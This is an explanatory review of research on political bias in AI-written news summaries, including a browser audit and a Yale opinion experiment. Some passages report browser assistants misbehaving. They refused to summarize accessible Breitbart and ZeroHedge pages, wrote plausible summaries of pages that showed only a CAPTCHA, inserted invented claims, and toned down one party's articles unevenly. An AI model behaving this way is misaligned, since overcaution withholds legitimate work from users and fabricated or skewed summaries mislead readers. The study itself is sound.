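*When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) found that summaries combining several articles underrepresented the center and overrepresented the right when models received equal numbers of articles from the left, center and right. The researchers collected 742 articles on 181 events, with at least one outlet from each group for every event, and had 13 freely downloadable models write a single summary per event. An equal share of the summary would be 33% for each group. By their measure, the center got between 4% and 22%, depending on the model, and the right got between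 38% and 66%.

The two studies used different models and tasks, but much of the contradiction may come from how they measured political stance. Kennedy and colleagues used a large chatbot model that often labels articles as centrist. Huang and colleagues used a small classifier trained on political news and treated its confidence in each label as that stance's share of the summary. For the articles, they used political ratings of the outlets instead of the classifier. If the classifier seldom gives "center" a high score, even a word-for-word copy of the articles would seem to leave the center out. Scoring the articles with the classifier too would show how much of the imbalance comes from summarizing.

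Their study is more useful for what it shows about fairness when a summary has several sources. Suppose three of five articles on the Harwick bus vote come from left-leaning outlets, one from a centrist outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. A summary that follows its sources would give the left-leaning perspective 60% of the space and the other two 20% each. A summary that treats the three perspectives equally would give each a third. Either division is defensible, but a summary has to choose between them, and one written in an entirely neutral tone may not match either.

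Huang and colleagues used five measures: neutral tone, equal shares, shares that match the sources, how many of the people and organizations in the articles appear in the summary, and whether the summary keeps the articles' attitude toward the main ones. No model family scored best on all five. Medium-sized models generally did better than the largest ones, so building bigger models may not solve the problem. The order in which the models received the articles made no significant difference.

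Instructions to be fair improved some measures for some models, but in all three model families they also made the summaries mention fewer of the people and organizations in the articles. None of the instructions did much to preserve the articles' attitude toward particular people. A company that adds "be balanced" to its instructions may therefore get a more even summary that leaves out some of those involved.

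### Outlet names and changes of tone

An outlet's name may also affect how a model treats an article. Park and Kim (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models the same articles under different outlet names, from The Guardian and HuffPost to Fox News and Breitbart. They were testing for anchoring, in which the first piece of information influences the judgment of everything after it.

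When asked to rate the politics of an article labeled with an outlet's name, all six main models tended to move their ratings toward that outlet's known politics. Even invented names such as "Patriot's Chronicle" and "Freedom Sentinel" moved Qwen 2.5's average rating about 0.36 to the right, on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Qwen 2.5 is made by Alibaba.

Outlet names had a much less clear effect on summaries. Park and Kim had a classifier score summaries from 0 for left to 2 for right. Qwen's summaries averaged 0.87 with a left-leaning outlet name, 0.72 with a centrist one and 0.92 with a right-leaning one, so both the left-leaning and right-leaning names produced summaries that scored further right than those with the centrist name. Of the five models, only Google's Gemma 2 had scores that rose steadily from the left-leaning name to the centrist one to the right-leaning one, and they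 rose only from 0.69 to 0.76.

How positively or negatively the summaries presented people and organizations also changed with the outlet name. For the most sensitive model, from the French company Mistral, the share of people and organizations presented negatively changed by about 16 percentage points on average. But the change was nearly the same for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning names. The models also chose words somewhat randomly, so two summaries under the same name would have differed too, and much of the change may have little to do with the names.

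Some summaries still changed noticeably with the outlet named. In Gemma's summaries of an article about an Obama speech, Obama "cast Trump as a threat" when the article carried HuffPost's name and "painted Trump as a threat" when it carried the BBC's. When it carried Breitbart's name, the summary left out the phrase. Meta's Llama 3.3 once added a note that the article did not seem to be from Breitbart, given its tone.

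Five people then judged the politics of summaries of ten articles, each in three versions with different outlet names. In 34 of 50 cases, they saw a political difference between the versions. They did not rate several summaries under the same name for comparison, so it is unclear how many of these differences came from the names. In the only set of ratings the paper prints in full, three of the five placed the summary with the right-leaning outlet name further left than the one with the centrist name.

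The stronger effect on ratings could mislead researchers who use language models as judges. If an article is labeled as coming from Fox News but its summary isn't, the judge may rate the article as more right-leaning because of its publisher. The summary would then appear to have moved toward the center even if its stance was the same. Removing outlet names from both texts before judging would avoid this.

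Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, measured changes in tone, which are easy to confuse with changes in political stance. They report that four models changed the framing of a text in 21.86% of summaries, where framing means a positive, neutral or negative tone, as labeled by another model. This figure averages results for news interviews and Amazon product reviews. For 1,000 interviews from NPR and CNN alone, the models changed the tone in 22% to 26% of cases.

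Most of these changes were between negative and neutral. Between 9% and 13% of the interviews went from negative to neutral, and 7% to 9% went from neutral to negative. Fewer than 1% switched between positive and negative. A summary of an interview about a flood can become less gloomy without favoring any party, so the figure doesn't measure political shifts. A summary can also drop one party's best argument without changing the tone.

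Alessa and colleagues also checked whether summaries concentrate on the beginning of a text, and by their measure 4% to 6% of the interview summaries did. This could matter politically if a guest who speaks late in an interview disagrees with the one who speaks first. The researchers assume, based on earlier psychology research, that such changes influence readers, but they did not test this.

### Why fidelity and neutrality conflict

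The studies above disagree partly because they want different things from a summary. Fidelity means keeping the author's stance, and neutrality means taking no side. For a neutral article the two goals coincide. For a partisan one they can't both be met in full, as a little arithmetic shows. On the scale from −1 to +1, let a be the article's stance and s the summary's. The summary misses fidelity by |s − a| and neutrality by |s|, and whatever the summary says,

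|s − a| + |s| ≥ |a|.

A strongly right-leaning article has a stance of a = 1. A summary at 0 is neutral but a full point away from the article's stance, while a summary at 1 is faithful to the article but fully partisan. A summary at 0.5 is half a point away from both neutrality and the article's stance. Better models can't remove this conflict, because it follows from how neutrality and faithfulness are defined.

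*News is More than a Collection of Facts* (Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah, 2025) shows how neutral wording can lose information. A 2002 article by the Japanese agency Kyodo News quoted campaign groups that strongly condemned a US plan on climate change. A summary saying only that the groups criticized the plan would be accurate and neutral, but readers would not learn how severe the criticism was or that the journalist had chosen to quote it.

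The researchers looked for ways to keep morally loaded language in summaries. They tested several instructions on a Llama model, using 60 articles in which people had already marked such words. When simply asked for a summary, the model kept an average of 5.9 of the marked words. It kept 8.8 when a classifier first picked out the words that seemed morally loaded and the researchers asked the model to keep them. Scores on automatic tests of summary quality stayed about the same.

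Eight media and communication experts rated from 1 to 5 how well the summaries preserved the articles' moral framing. The plain summaries averaged 2.83, and those that used the classifier's list averaged 3.96. Ordinary readers saw a smaller improvement, from 3.15 to 3.40. The number of quotations was one of the clearest differences. The articles contained 4.3 quoted passages on average, the plain summaries 1.2, and the summaries that used the classifier's list 3.4.

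A general instruction to preserve the author's moral view may also lead a model to add views the author never expressed. When the model had to find the moral language itself, 23% of the experts' comments on its summaries were complaints that it had added moral language to neutral passages, compared with 2% when it was given the classifier's list.

Careful attribution can ease the conflict. The faithful summary of the Harwick column says that "a Courier columnist urges" councillors to keep the buses free, which tells readers what the columnist wanted without taking a position. But a classifier that scores the text as a whole might label this summary as favorable to free buses, because most of its content is. Studies that rely on such labels can therefore count a well-attributed opinion as bias.

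Attribution is harder with an ordinary news report, because the stance may lie in the reporter's choice of facts rather than in any sentence a summary could attribute. Attribution also doesn't determine how much space each side should get when a summary combines several articles.

Whether a summary should be neutral or keep the article's stance depends on why someone reads it. A neutral summary may suit someone who only wants the news, but a person deciding whether to read a column needs to know what it argues. Liscio and colleagues suggest showing a neutral summary next to one that keeps the original framing. Readers could then see what the neutral version leaves out, but many people use summaries to read less, and this would give them more to read.

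Whether a neutral summary of a partisan article counts as an improvement depends on the researchers' goal. Liu and colleagues count it as an error, while Xia and colleagues, who audited web browsers, count it as a reduction in bias. But even someone who wants neutral summaries has reason to object if a system neutralizes one party's articles more than the other's. Xia and colleagues found that browsers neutralize pro-Republican articles more than pro-Democratic ones.

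## The audit of 41,331 summaries in three web browsers

In laboratory tests, researchers write the instructions that language models follow when summarizing articles, but browser makers write their own and keep them private. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia and colleagues audited three browsers from outside the companies that make them. They compared 13,777 political news articles with the summaries that Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet produced in February and March 2026.

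### How the researchers collected the summaries

The articles came from 15 US outlets. Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets, places five of them on the left (MSNBC, the New York Times, CNN, NBC News and the Guardian), five near the center (the Associated Press, Reuters, The Hill, Forbes and CBS News) and five on the right (Reason, The Free Press, the Wall Street Journal, OANN and Fox News). The researchers drew 1,000 articles with political headlines from each outlet, published between January 2024 and June 2025, a period that includes the 2024 presidential election and the first months of Donald Trump's second term.

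A script then opened each article in each browser and, as a reader would, asked the built-in assistant for its standard summary. It saved each summary and started a new conversation every time so that one summary could not affect the next. Google's Gemini wrote the summaries in Chrome, and Microsoft's Copilot wrote those in Edge. The researchers used Chrome and Comet without a subscription but had an institutional one for Edge, so a home user of Edge may get somewhat different summaries.

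The audit excluded Breitbart and ZeroHedge before collection began because the browsers consistently refused to summarize their pages, although the articles themselves were accessible. Comet, for example, gave the user's or organization's settings as the reason it could not open Breitbart. These refusals also affect what news people see, but comparing articles with their summaries cannot measure that effect.

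When a page displayed a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors, instead of the article, Chrome's assistant sometimes wrote a plausible summary. The researchers discarded 628 Chrome summaries because such a puzzle was on the screen, compared with seven each for Edge and Comet. Ordinary readers encounter far fewer of these puzzles than scripts do, but a reader who can't see the article can't tell where such a summary came from.

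Xia and colleagues kept only articles that all three browsers had summarized, then removed very short texts and pages that were purely video or podcasts. Each of the remaining 13,777 articles has three summaries, for a total of 41,331. Because the browsers summarized the same articles, a difference between two browsers can't come from the articles.

### Who judged the texts

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labeled the articles and summaries. It scored political lean from −2 (far left) to +2 (far right), and stance toward each party from −1 (hostile) to +1 (favorable).

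Two people labeled 25 of the articles and their 75 summaries by hand. One annotator's labels matched the model's 80% of the time for political lean, 92% for stance toward Democrats and 82% for stance toward Republicans. The two people agreed with each other about as often, at 79%, 93% and 86%, so on this small sample the model's labels were roughly as reliable as a second person's. Most of the model's disagreements over political lean were between neighboring points on the scale, such as "left" and "center". Most of the summaries' shifts in lean were also one step, so the errors are about the same size as the changes.

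A further problem is that the model was instructed to judge the author's own framing and disregard views that the author "merely quotes, paraphrases, or describes". Under that rule, the faithful summary of the Harwick column should count as neutral, although the column favors free buses. The comparison would then record a stance shift even though readers of the summary learn exactly what the columnist wants.

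This affects more than a few articles, since another program labeled 7% of them as mostly opinion or personal experience and a further 15% as partly so. Some of the toning down in the results below may therefore only reflect the difference between making an argument and reporting one. That can't explain all of it, because most slanted articles got summaries labeled with the same slant.

### Mostly accurate, seldom perfect

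The audit tested accuracy by using GPT-5.5 to split each summary into sentences and check each sentence against the article. A sentence counted as supported only if the article backed every fact in it. The model's labels matched a person's for 94% of 880 sentences from 90 summaries.

On average, the source article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% contained something the article neither confirmed nor ruled out. Far fewer than 82.8% of the summaries were accurate in every sentence.

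| Browser | Supported sentences | Contradicted | Unverifiable | Fully accurate summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 88.3% | 1.8% | 9.9% | 25.3% |
| Comet | 83.4% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 42.1% |
| Chrome | 76.6% | 3.3% | 20.1% | 12.1% |

Edge had the highest sentence accuracy, but Comet had the most flawless summaries. Differences in length could explain this, since a longer summary has more chances to contain an error. If errors fell on sentences at random, a ten-sentence summary with Edge's accuracy would be flawless 29% of the time (0.883¹⁰), while a five-sentence summary with Comet's would be flawless 40% of the time (0.834⁵).

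Accuracy hardly depended on the outlet's politics. In Edge, for example, it was 88.5% for left-leaning outlets, 88.4% for centrist ones and 88.0% for right-leaning ones. Fox News, which leans right, and the Guardian, which leans left, had the least accurate summaries on average.

One annotator also sorted the errors in the 880 sentences by type. Of the 163 faulty sentences, 19 contradicted the article and 144 were unverifiable.

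| Type of error | Sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong attribution | 51 | One activist's forecast of an immigration raid becomes the view of activists and local officials |
| Overstated implication | 37 | Books removed by keyword become books removed by keyword "rather than academic merit" |
| Inaccurate wording | 27 | Trump made "few attempts" to reconcile with Nikki Haley, a rival in his party; in the summary he made none |
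| Material from elsewhere on the page | 19 | A place name comes from the title of an embedded video |
| Accurate added context | 19 | Two stock indexes gain the label "Indian" |
| Invented claim | 9 | Trump's refusal to give a date for the raids gains a reason, "security concerns" |
| Correction of the article | 1 | The summary gives the right title of a book by Anthony Fauci, the former US health official |

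The test was so strict that the summary in the last example lost a point for correcting a mistake in the article. About a quarter of the faulty sentences were harmless in this way or contained true information from outside the article.

Several of the other errors could matter politically. In the raid story, one rights advocate predicted that about 200 immigration agents would begin sweeps in Chicago before dawn, while local officials expected only that raids would take place in several cities. Attributing the advocate's forecast to both makes it seem better founded than it was. The invented "security concerns" make Trump's refusal to give details look responsible, while the phrase about academic merit makes the removal of the books look worse. These errors favor different sides, and the sample is too small to show whether one side benefits more.

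Xia and colleagues found nine invented claims in 90 summaries. They stress that such claims are rare, at about 1% of sentences, but each was in a different summary, so one summary in ten contained one. Because the sample is small, the true share of summaries could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. At one in ten, a person who reads one summary a day would see an invented claim about three times a month.

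Even so, the browsers had a lower error rate than the assistants in the European broadcasters' audit. The browsers' task was also easier, because a browser already has the right article open.

### How much slant the summaries removed

Averaged across the browsers, 28.3% of the 2,919 left-leaning articles and 33.3% of the 2,477 right-leaning articles received a less slanted summary. Xia and colleagues report a combined figure of 30.8%.

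They compare this with the 2.6% of neutral articles whose summaries gained a slant. But they also report that 94.7% of neutral articles kept a neutral summary, which leaves 5.3% that did not. The 2.6% is evidently the average of the shifts to the left and to the right, which together come to about twice as much.

Labeling errors alone would produce some apparent changes in slant. If the model mistakes a neutral article for a left-leaning one but labels its summary correctly, the summary wrongly appears less slanted than the article. If such errors are equally common in articles and summaries, they should move about as many texts away from neutral as toward it. In an average browser, however, about 1,650 slanted articles received less slanted summaries, while about 440 neutral articles received slanted ones. Random errors probably inflate both numbers, but they can't explain all of the toning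 down.

The result agrees with a smaller study of chatbots, *What Stays and What Goes* (2026), by Savgira, Kreiss and Hosseinmardi. According to Xia and colleagues, summarizing also reduced the ideological bias of news in that study, and the summaries differed between liberal and conservative outlets.

The audit doesn't show how much of the change is due to AI, because Xia and colleagues had no human summaries for comparison. A shorter text has less room for opinion, whoever writes it, and in the laboratory tests summaries written by people often had a different label from their articles too. In the audit, longer articles were more likely to lose their stance toward a party, as one would expect if shortening causes part of the change. The audit found no such link for general political lean.

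### Why the average lean barely moved

A common worry is that AI summaries push all news in one direction. The paper's label counts make it possible to check this by averaging the scores. For the articles, the calculation is

(−2 × 15 − 1 × 2,904 + 0 × 8,381 + 1 × 2,278 + 2 × 199) / 13,777 = −258 / 13,777 ≈ −0.019,

which is a trace to the left of center. The same calculation for each browser gives the third column below. The last column ignores direction and averages how far each text is from zero.

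| Texts | Labeled neutral | Average lean | Average distance from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 60.8% | −0.019 | 0.407 |
| Edge summaries | 74.8% | −0.063 | 0.254 |
| Comet summaries | 62.7% | −0.004 | 0.383 |
| Chrome summaries | 67.9% | −0.007 | 0.326 |

Comet and Chrome moved the average very slightly to the right, and Edge moved it slightly to the left. Edge's shift of 0.044 is equivalent to one article in 23 moving one step to the left while the rest did not move.

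The average lean can stay near zero even when many summaries differ in slant from their articles, because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. If one article scores −1, another scores +1, and both summaries score 0, the average lean is 0 before and after, but the average distance from neutral falls from 1 to 0. In the audit, this distance fell by 38% in Edge and 20% in Chrome, but only 6% in Comet.

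Comet toned down about a fifth of the slanted articles, some 1,080 in all, but the number of neutral texts rose by only 261. Few articles were slanted enough for a summary to reduce their slant without making them neutral. Comet must therefore have added a slant to several hundred neutral articles, so the claim that browsers make news more neutral is weak for Comet.

The near-zero average also reflects a mix of news that few people read. The sample contains similar numbers of articles from left, center and right, while many people read mainly one side. If someone reads conservative columns in Edge, the shifts all go the same way, with no shifts from left-leaning articles to offset them.

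The direction also differed by subject. On immigration, 10% of neutral articles received left-leaning summaries and 2% received right-leaning ones. The browsers also toned down 36% of right-leaning immigration articles, compared with 16% of left-leaning ones. On Israel and the Middle East, they toned down left-leaning articles more often than right-leaning ones (45% to 33%), and the same was true on guns (36% to 28%). In the laboratory study that used the Polarization Index, default summaries resembled pro-Democratic ones more on guns than on any other issue. The two results on guns are hard to reconcile, though the audit had only 162 articles on the subject.

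When summaries of neutral articles took on a slant, it was usually toward the politics of the outlet. Nine percent of neutral articles from right-leaning outlets received right-leaning summaries, and 1% received left-leaning ones. For left-leaning outlets, 6% received left-leaning summaries and almost none received right-leaning ones. The outlet's name may have influenced the assistant, or the articles may have contained a faint slant that the summaries made easier to see. Removing the outlet's name from the page before asking for a summary would help distinguish between these explanations.

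### Pro-Republican articles and Edge

The share of partisan articles that received a more neutral summary varied by group, as the following table shows.

| Articles | Number | Edge | Chrome | Comet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-Republican | 835 | 53% | 40% | 31% | 41.2% |
| Anti-Republican | 4,203 | 24% | 24% | 20% | 22.6% |
| Pro-Democratic | 752 | 37% | 38% | 30% | 34.9% |
| Anti-Democratic | 2,136 | 37% | 33% | 30% | 33.3% |
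| Left-leaning | 2,919 | 34% | 30% | 21% | 28.3% |
| Right-leaning | 2,477 | 53% | 28% | 19% | 33.3% |

The summaries were almost twice as likely to tone down an article that praised Republicans as one that criticized them. The summaries toned down articles praising Democrats and articles criticizing them at nearly the same rate.

On average, the summaries were slightly less hostile to both parties than the articles were. On the scale from −1 to +1, the average stance toward Republicans rose from −0.24 in the articles to between −0.21 and −0.20 in the summaries, and the average stance toward Democrats rose from −0.10 to between −0.07 and −0.06. Pro-Republican articles lost their stance at a higher rate than anti-Republican ones, but the sample contained five times as many anti-Republican articles. As a result, about 950 anti-Republican articles lost their hostility in an average browser,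 while about 340 pro-Republican articles lost their approval. The difference in rates matters most to people who write pro-Republican articles or mainly read them.

Xia and colleagues offer two explanations for the unequal rates. One is that the articles cause the difference. They read 20 partisan articles and their 60 summaries, and found that praise usually came through positive framing, selective emphasis or one-sided quotation, which a summary easily loses. Criticism was more often the substance of the article, so a summary had to keep it.

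This alone would predict that pro-Democratic articles also lose their stance more often than anti-Democratic ones, but they did so only slightly more often. The researchers' second observation helps explain the small difference: attacks on Democrats were often a side theme in articles that mainly praised Republicans, and a summary can drop a side theme. The labels support this, since 27% of anti-Democratic articles were also pro-Republican, while only 14% of anti-Republican articles were also pro-Democratic. Together, the two observations fit the overall pattern fairly well, but they come from five articles of each kind.

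The other explanation is that the product is biased, and the evidence for this is about Edge. Edge toned down only slightly more left-leaning articles than Chrome did (34% against 30%), but almost twice as many right-leaning ones (53% against 28%). Both browsers summarized the same articles, so the articles' content alone can't explain the gap. The gap also remained when the researchers controlled for outlet, topic and article length.

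Edge's wording fits the same pattern. In one case, Comet summarized an article as arguing that it is misleading to blame Trump for something. In Edge's version, the article "discusses whether Trump is responsible" and argues that a critic "oversimplifies key facts". The reader still learns that the author objects to the criticism, but in milder terms.

Edge also usually introduced its output as a "clear, concise summary". In 3.5% of cases it wrote "neutral" instead of "concise", with a rate of 6.6% for pro-Republican articles and 1.9% for pro-Democratic ones. Something in pro-Republican articles therefore seems to prompt extra neutrality from the assistant. But the word replaced "concise" in only about 55 summaries of pro-Republican articles, while Edge toned down about 440 such articles, so it accompanied only a small part of the toning down.

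On a cautious reading, the articles explain much of the asymmetry between the parties, and Edge adds some of its own. Edge's contribution could come from the language model, Microsoft's instructions or a safety rule, and outside auditors can't tell which. A general rule to soften contested claims, for example, could affect one side's articles more, without any deliberate preference, if the model treats more of that side's claims as contested. The companies change these products often, so the figures apply to the versions of early 2026.

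### How a summary can add fear

On average, 56.1% of articles that expressed anger had less angry summaries, and only 2.3% of articles without anger had angry ones. Edge reduced anger most often, in 73% of cases. The summaries reduced negative language in general for 34.8% of negative articles and added it for 8.8% of the others.

Fear was the exception, with the browsers reducing it in 21.2% of the articles that expressed it but introducing it in 11.7% of those that did not. In Comet the two rates were close, at 17% and 14%. For articles on immigration, the browsers introduced fear at a slightly higher rate (22%) than they removed it (17%), though that difference could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 also agreed least with the human annotator on fear, at 74%.

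To find out how this happens, the researchers read 70 articles that expressed no fear but whose three summaries all did, and 159 neutral articles whose three summaries were all negative. They found little invented material, but the summaries had moved criticism or threat to the front and dropped the hedges and context around it.

For example, an MSNBC article examined the "DOGE dividend", a proposal to send Americans checks from the savings of the Trump administration's cost-cutting program. Its 20 paragraphs included background, quotations from both sides and detailed arithmetic. The summaries opened with the verdict that the checks were "almost certainly not going to happen and were never realistic". That may well be a correct account of the article's conclusion, but readers of the summaries don't see the argument that led to it, so they can't judge whether the conclusion is too strong.

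In another case, an article in The Hill described a contested Democratic primary with some nuance, but the summaries used words such as "flashpoint" and "conflict". Changing the order of facts could have a similar effect. One article opened by reporting that a fire was under control and then explained how it had started. The summaries gave the same facts but began with the outbreak, so readers read about the danger before learning that it was over.

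An accuracy check would find little wrong with these summaries, as with the Harwick summary that left out the rail closure, but they leave readers with a darker view of events. The researchers chose cases in which all three summaries had changed in the same direction, so the cases show how summaries become more fearful but not how often each cause is responsible.

### Relief from partisan heat, or loss of the author's judgment

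Xia and colleagues call the toning down a reduction of bias, but they discuss both sides of the matter.

In favor of calmer summaries, the paper cites research that biased, highly partisan news polarizes people and makes them more hostile to the other party. Negative reporting also lowers people's well-being and drives many away from news and politics. A calm summary may give such people some political news when they would otherwise get none. The browsers also wrote clearer summaries for 80.3% of the articles that were hard to follow, and summaries without sensational or clickbait features for 86.6% of the articles that had them.

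One argument against toning down summaries is that tone informs readers. A journalist's choice of words can convey that an event is urgent or that an official behaved badly, a point Liscio and colleagues also make. Opinionated wording lets readers see where the journalist stands, and a toned-down summary removes that cue. Liu and colleagues would count every such summary as an error. Summaries can also be dull, and 78.0% of highly engaging articles received less engaging summaries.

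How much a reader loses depends on what the summary removes. Little is lost if a report calls a tax plan "disastrous" and the summary gives the plan's cost instead, but if a column argues that a minister lied and the summary mentions only a debate about the minister's honesty, the reader misses the column's point. A count of labels would record both changes as the same shift toward neutral. The researchers' reading of 20 articles suggests that the first kind is more common, because praise and framing tended to disappear while substantive criticism survived. The softened objection in Edge's summary about Trump is closer to the second kind.

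Uneven relief is also harder to defend. A conservative writer has reason to complain about Edge even if every single summary is reasonable.

The audit can't show whether the summaries calm readers or mislead them, because no readers took part. It also covers only US news in English, and its five-point scale, built around two parties, wouldn't suit a country with several major parties. Xia and colleagues name experiments on readers as the next step. *When AI Rewrites the News* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind. About 180 US participants read news that a language model had rewritten with a neutral or extreme tone and with balanced or one-sided framing, and another 45 served as a baseline. However, the experiment tested rewritten articles, not browser summaries.

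Researchers could use the audit's material for a closer test. For many articles, Edge produced a neutral summary and Comet a slanted one. Researchers could randomly assign people to read the article, Edge's summary or Comet's summary, and then ask them all about the policy or politician concerned. Any difference between the two summary groups would show the combined effect of all the differences between the summaries, including length, accuracy and tone. To isolate tone, the researchers would have to choose pairs that report the same facts.

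## The Yale experiment in which accurate summaries shifted opinions

Unlike the browser audit, an experiment led from Yale University measured how AI summaries affect people's opinions (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026, *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*). The researchers had 1,912 Americans read about two events in US history and then asked for their views on related political issues. Some read text from Wikipedia, and others read summaries by GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. People who read GPT-4o's default summaries gave slightly more liberal answers than people who read Wikipedia, even though the summaries were accurate and the researchers hadn't asked the model for a political angle.

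### Four versions of the same history

The first event was the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, when about 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The second began in 1968, when student groups known as the Third World Liberation Front started campaigning for courses on the histories and cultures of students of color. Their protests led universities to set up Ethnic Studies departments.

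The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four versions, and the participant read about both events in that version:

- Wikipedia's articles, lightly edited to match the AI texts in length;
- default summaries, for which GPT-4o had the role of a historian and teacher but no political instruction;
- summaries with a liberal framing;
- summaries with a conservative framing.

In a companion paper, *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) explain how they produced the slanted versions. They first gave the model questions on political issues from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American opinion, along with liberal or conservative answers. Then they asked for the summary, so the model wrote as though it held those opinions. The texts were six to eight paragraphs long.

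After each text, participants answered questions about issues it touched on, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use their curricula to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged the scores across the two events. They had preregistered the experiment.

| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's d |
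|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| Default AI | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| Liberal AI | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| Conservative AI | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

All three differences are statistically significant, and the results were similar for each event on its own. (Rounding explains why the liberal averages differ by 0.20 and not 0.21.)

### What a tenth of a point means

A difference of 0.10 would result if one reader in ten gave answers one full step more liberal and the other nine didn't change. It would be 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, like the one in the Harwick example. If one person were picked at random from each group, the reader of the default summaries would be the more liberal of the two about 54% of the time. The same comparison gives about 58% for the liberal summaries.

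Shu and colleagues describe the effect of the default summaries as a shift from a moderate stance toward a somewhat liberal one, which makes it sound larger than it is. A score of 3 is moderate and 4 is somewhat liberal. Wikipedia's readers were already almost halfway between the two, and readers of the default summaries were just past halfway.

The estimate is also imprecise. An effect size of 0.14 for a difference of 0.10 implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of about 0.7. With roughly 478 people per version, the 95% margin of error is

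1.96 × 0.7 × √(2/478) ≈ 0.09,

so the true effect of the default summaries could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.19. Karell had doubted that there would be any effect. In an interview for Dolan's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (2026), he said he had thought a null result quite likely, because he didn't expect one short summary to have much impact.

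### Who moved

Compared with Wikipedia, the liberal summaries had nearly the same effect on all three groups, moving liberals by 0.205, moderates by 0.177 and conservatives by 0.190. The conservatives in this experiment didn't resist the liberal summaries or harden their views in response, although psychologists have found that people sometimes do so when information contradicts their politics.

The conservative summaries shifted conservatives' opinions by 0.173 in the conservative direction and had no significant effect on moderates or liberals. Moderates may still have moved, because the average shift was 0.11. If the three groups were equal in size and liberals did not move, moderates must have moved by about 0.16.

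Shu and colleagues suggest that the liberal instruction matched the model's existing lean while the conservative one went against it, which could have made the conservative texts less persuasive. This fits Kennedy and colleagues' finding that GPT-5 wrote recognizably left-leaning summaries more reliably than right-leaning ones. The choice of events may also have contributed, because a strike and a protest against exclusion give a sympathetic writer plenty of material, and an accurate conservative account has to use the same facts.

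The result for the default summaries is harder to interpret. They moved the sample as a whole, but not liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. Most of this could be a matter of sample size. If each ideological group made up a third of the sample, about 160 people in each group read each version, and the margin of error grows to

1.96 × 0.7 × √(2/160) ≈ 0.15.

An effect of 0.10 would fall within that margin, while the slanted summaries' effects of 0.17 to 0.21 would slightly exceed it. Shu and colleagues found this pattern.

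They also ran a Bayesian analysis, which compares how well "no effect" and "some effect" predict the data. It gave moderate evidence that the default summaries had no effect in any of the three groups. That can't be exactly right if the overall effect is real, because the overall effect is roughly the average of the effects in the groups. But the result depends on how large an effect the researchers think possible. If they allow for large effects, "no effect" can fit the data better than "some effect" even when the true effect is 0.10.

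Chance differences between the randomly assigned groups may also have contributed. Suppose liberals average 4.2 on these questions and conservatives 2.8, and the default group happened to include 3 percentage points more liberals and 3 fewer conservatives than the Wikipedia group. The default group would then score about 0.04 higher before reading anything. An imbalance of that size is common with 478 people per version. It would affect the overall comparison, which did not adjust for ideology, but not the comparisons within each ideological group. Adjusting the overall comparison for ideology would show how much of the 0.10 difference remains.

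The evidence that deliberately slanted summaries shift readers' opinions is fairly strong, but the evidence that the default summaries do so is weaker. Readers of the liberal and conservative summaries, both written by the same model, ended up 0.31 points apart, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations.

### Better recall, and labels that made no difference

*Generating the Past* reports two experiments on what readers learned. The second appears to be the experiment described above, since the number of participants, the events, the four versions and the ethics approval are all the same. The two papers are therefore not independent evidence, but together they show how the same texts affected knowledge and opinion.

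In the first experiment, 193 people read about the Seattle strike in either a text by University of Washington historians or a ChatGPT summary, then answered factual questions. ChatGPT had an advantage because its instructions included the questions and their answers. In the second experiment, the researchers removed this advantage by asking only questions that every version answered. In both experiments, readers of the AI summary remembered more, with an effect size of 0.48, more than three times the default summaries' effect on opinion. Karell and colleagues think clearer writing is the likely reason, since the AI texts had shorter sentences and better readability scores than Wikipedia's. They tested recall only right after participants finished reading.

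Readers of the liberal and conservative summaries also remembered more than readers of Wikipedia, and readers of the conservative version did slightly better than readers of the default one. A slanted summary can thus improve people's factual knowledge while shifting their opinions. As with Ecker's headlines on opinion pieces, a factual quiz alone would not detect the change in opinion.

The researchers told half of the participants whether a person or an AI had written the text. This made no significant difference to how much readers of the AI summaries remembered. Labels don't seem to make AI text less persuasive either. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read persuasive messages about public policies. The messages were equally persuasive whether the label named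 an AI or a human expert as the author, although most participants believed the label.

Telling people that a chatbot intends to persuade them does seem to make it less persuasive. In the experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), some participants saw a card before the conversation that disclosed the chatbot's aim and exact instructions. The card weakened persuasion by an estimated 2 points or more on each of the study's 60 British policy issues, while a plain label had little effect. But a default summary has no persuasive instructions to disclose. Any lean comes from the model's training, and a company would have to measure it before it could warn readers.

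### How much applies to news

Shu and colleagues deliberately chose events that few people know well. Karell told Dolan that they would probably have found no effect if they had used the attacks of September 11, 2001 or the January 6 riot at the US Capitol, since many people already hold strong views about them. By the same reasoning, a summary of another story about Donald Trump should change few Americans' opinions, but a summary about an unfamiliar bill, a foreign election or a bus scheme in a town like Harwick might change more. Much political news is unfamiliar when it first appears.

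The summaries in the experiment also differed from a browser's in that they weren't based on a particular article. GPT-4o wrote the default versions from its training, so it could choose among all the facts it had learned about the strike. A browser's assistant has to work from the article on the page, which leaves less room for the model's own lean. In the audit by Xia and colleagues, the average lean of the news barely changed. The experiment is closer to asking a chatbot an open question about the background to a story.

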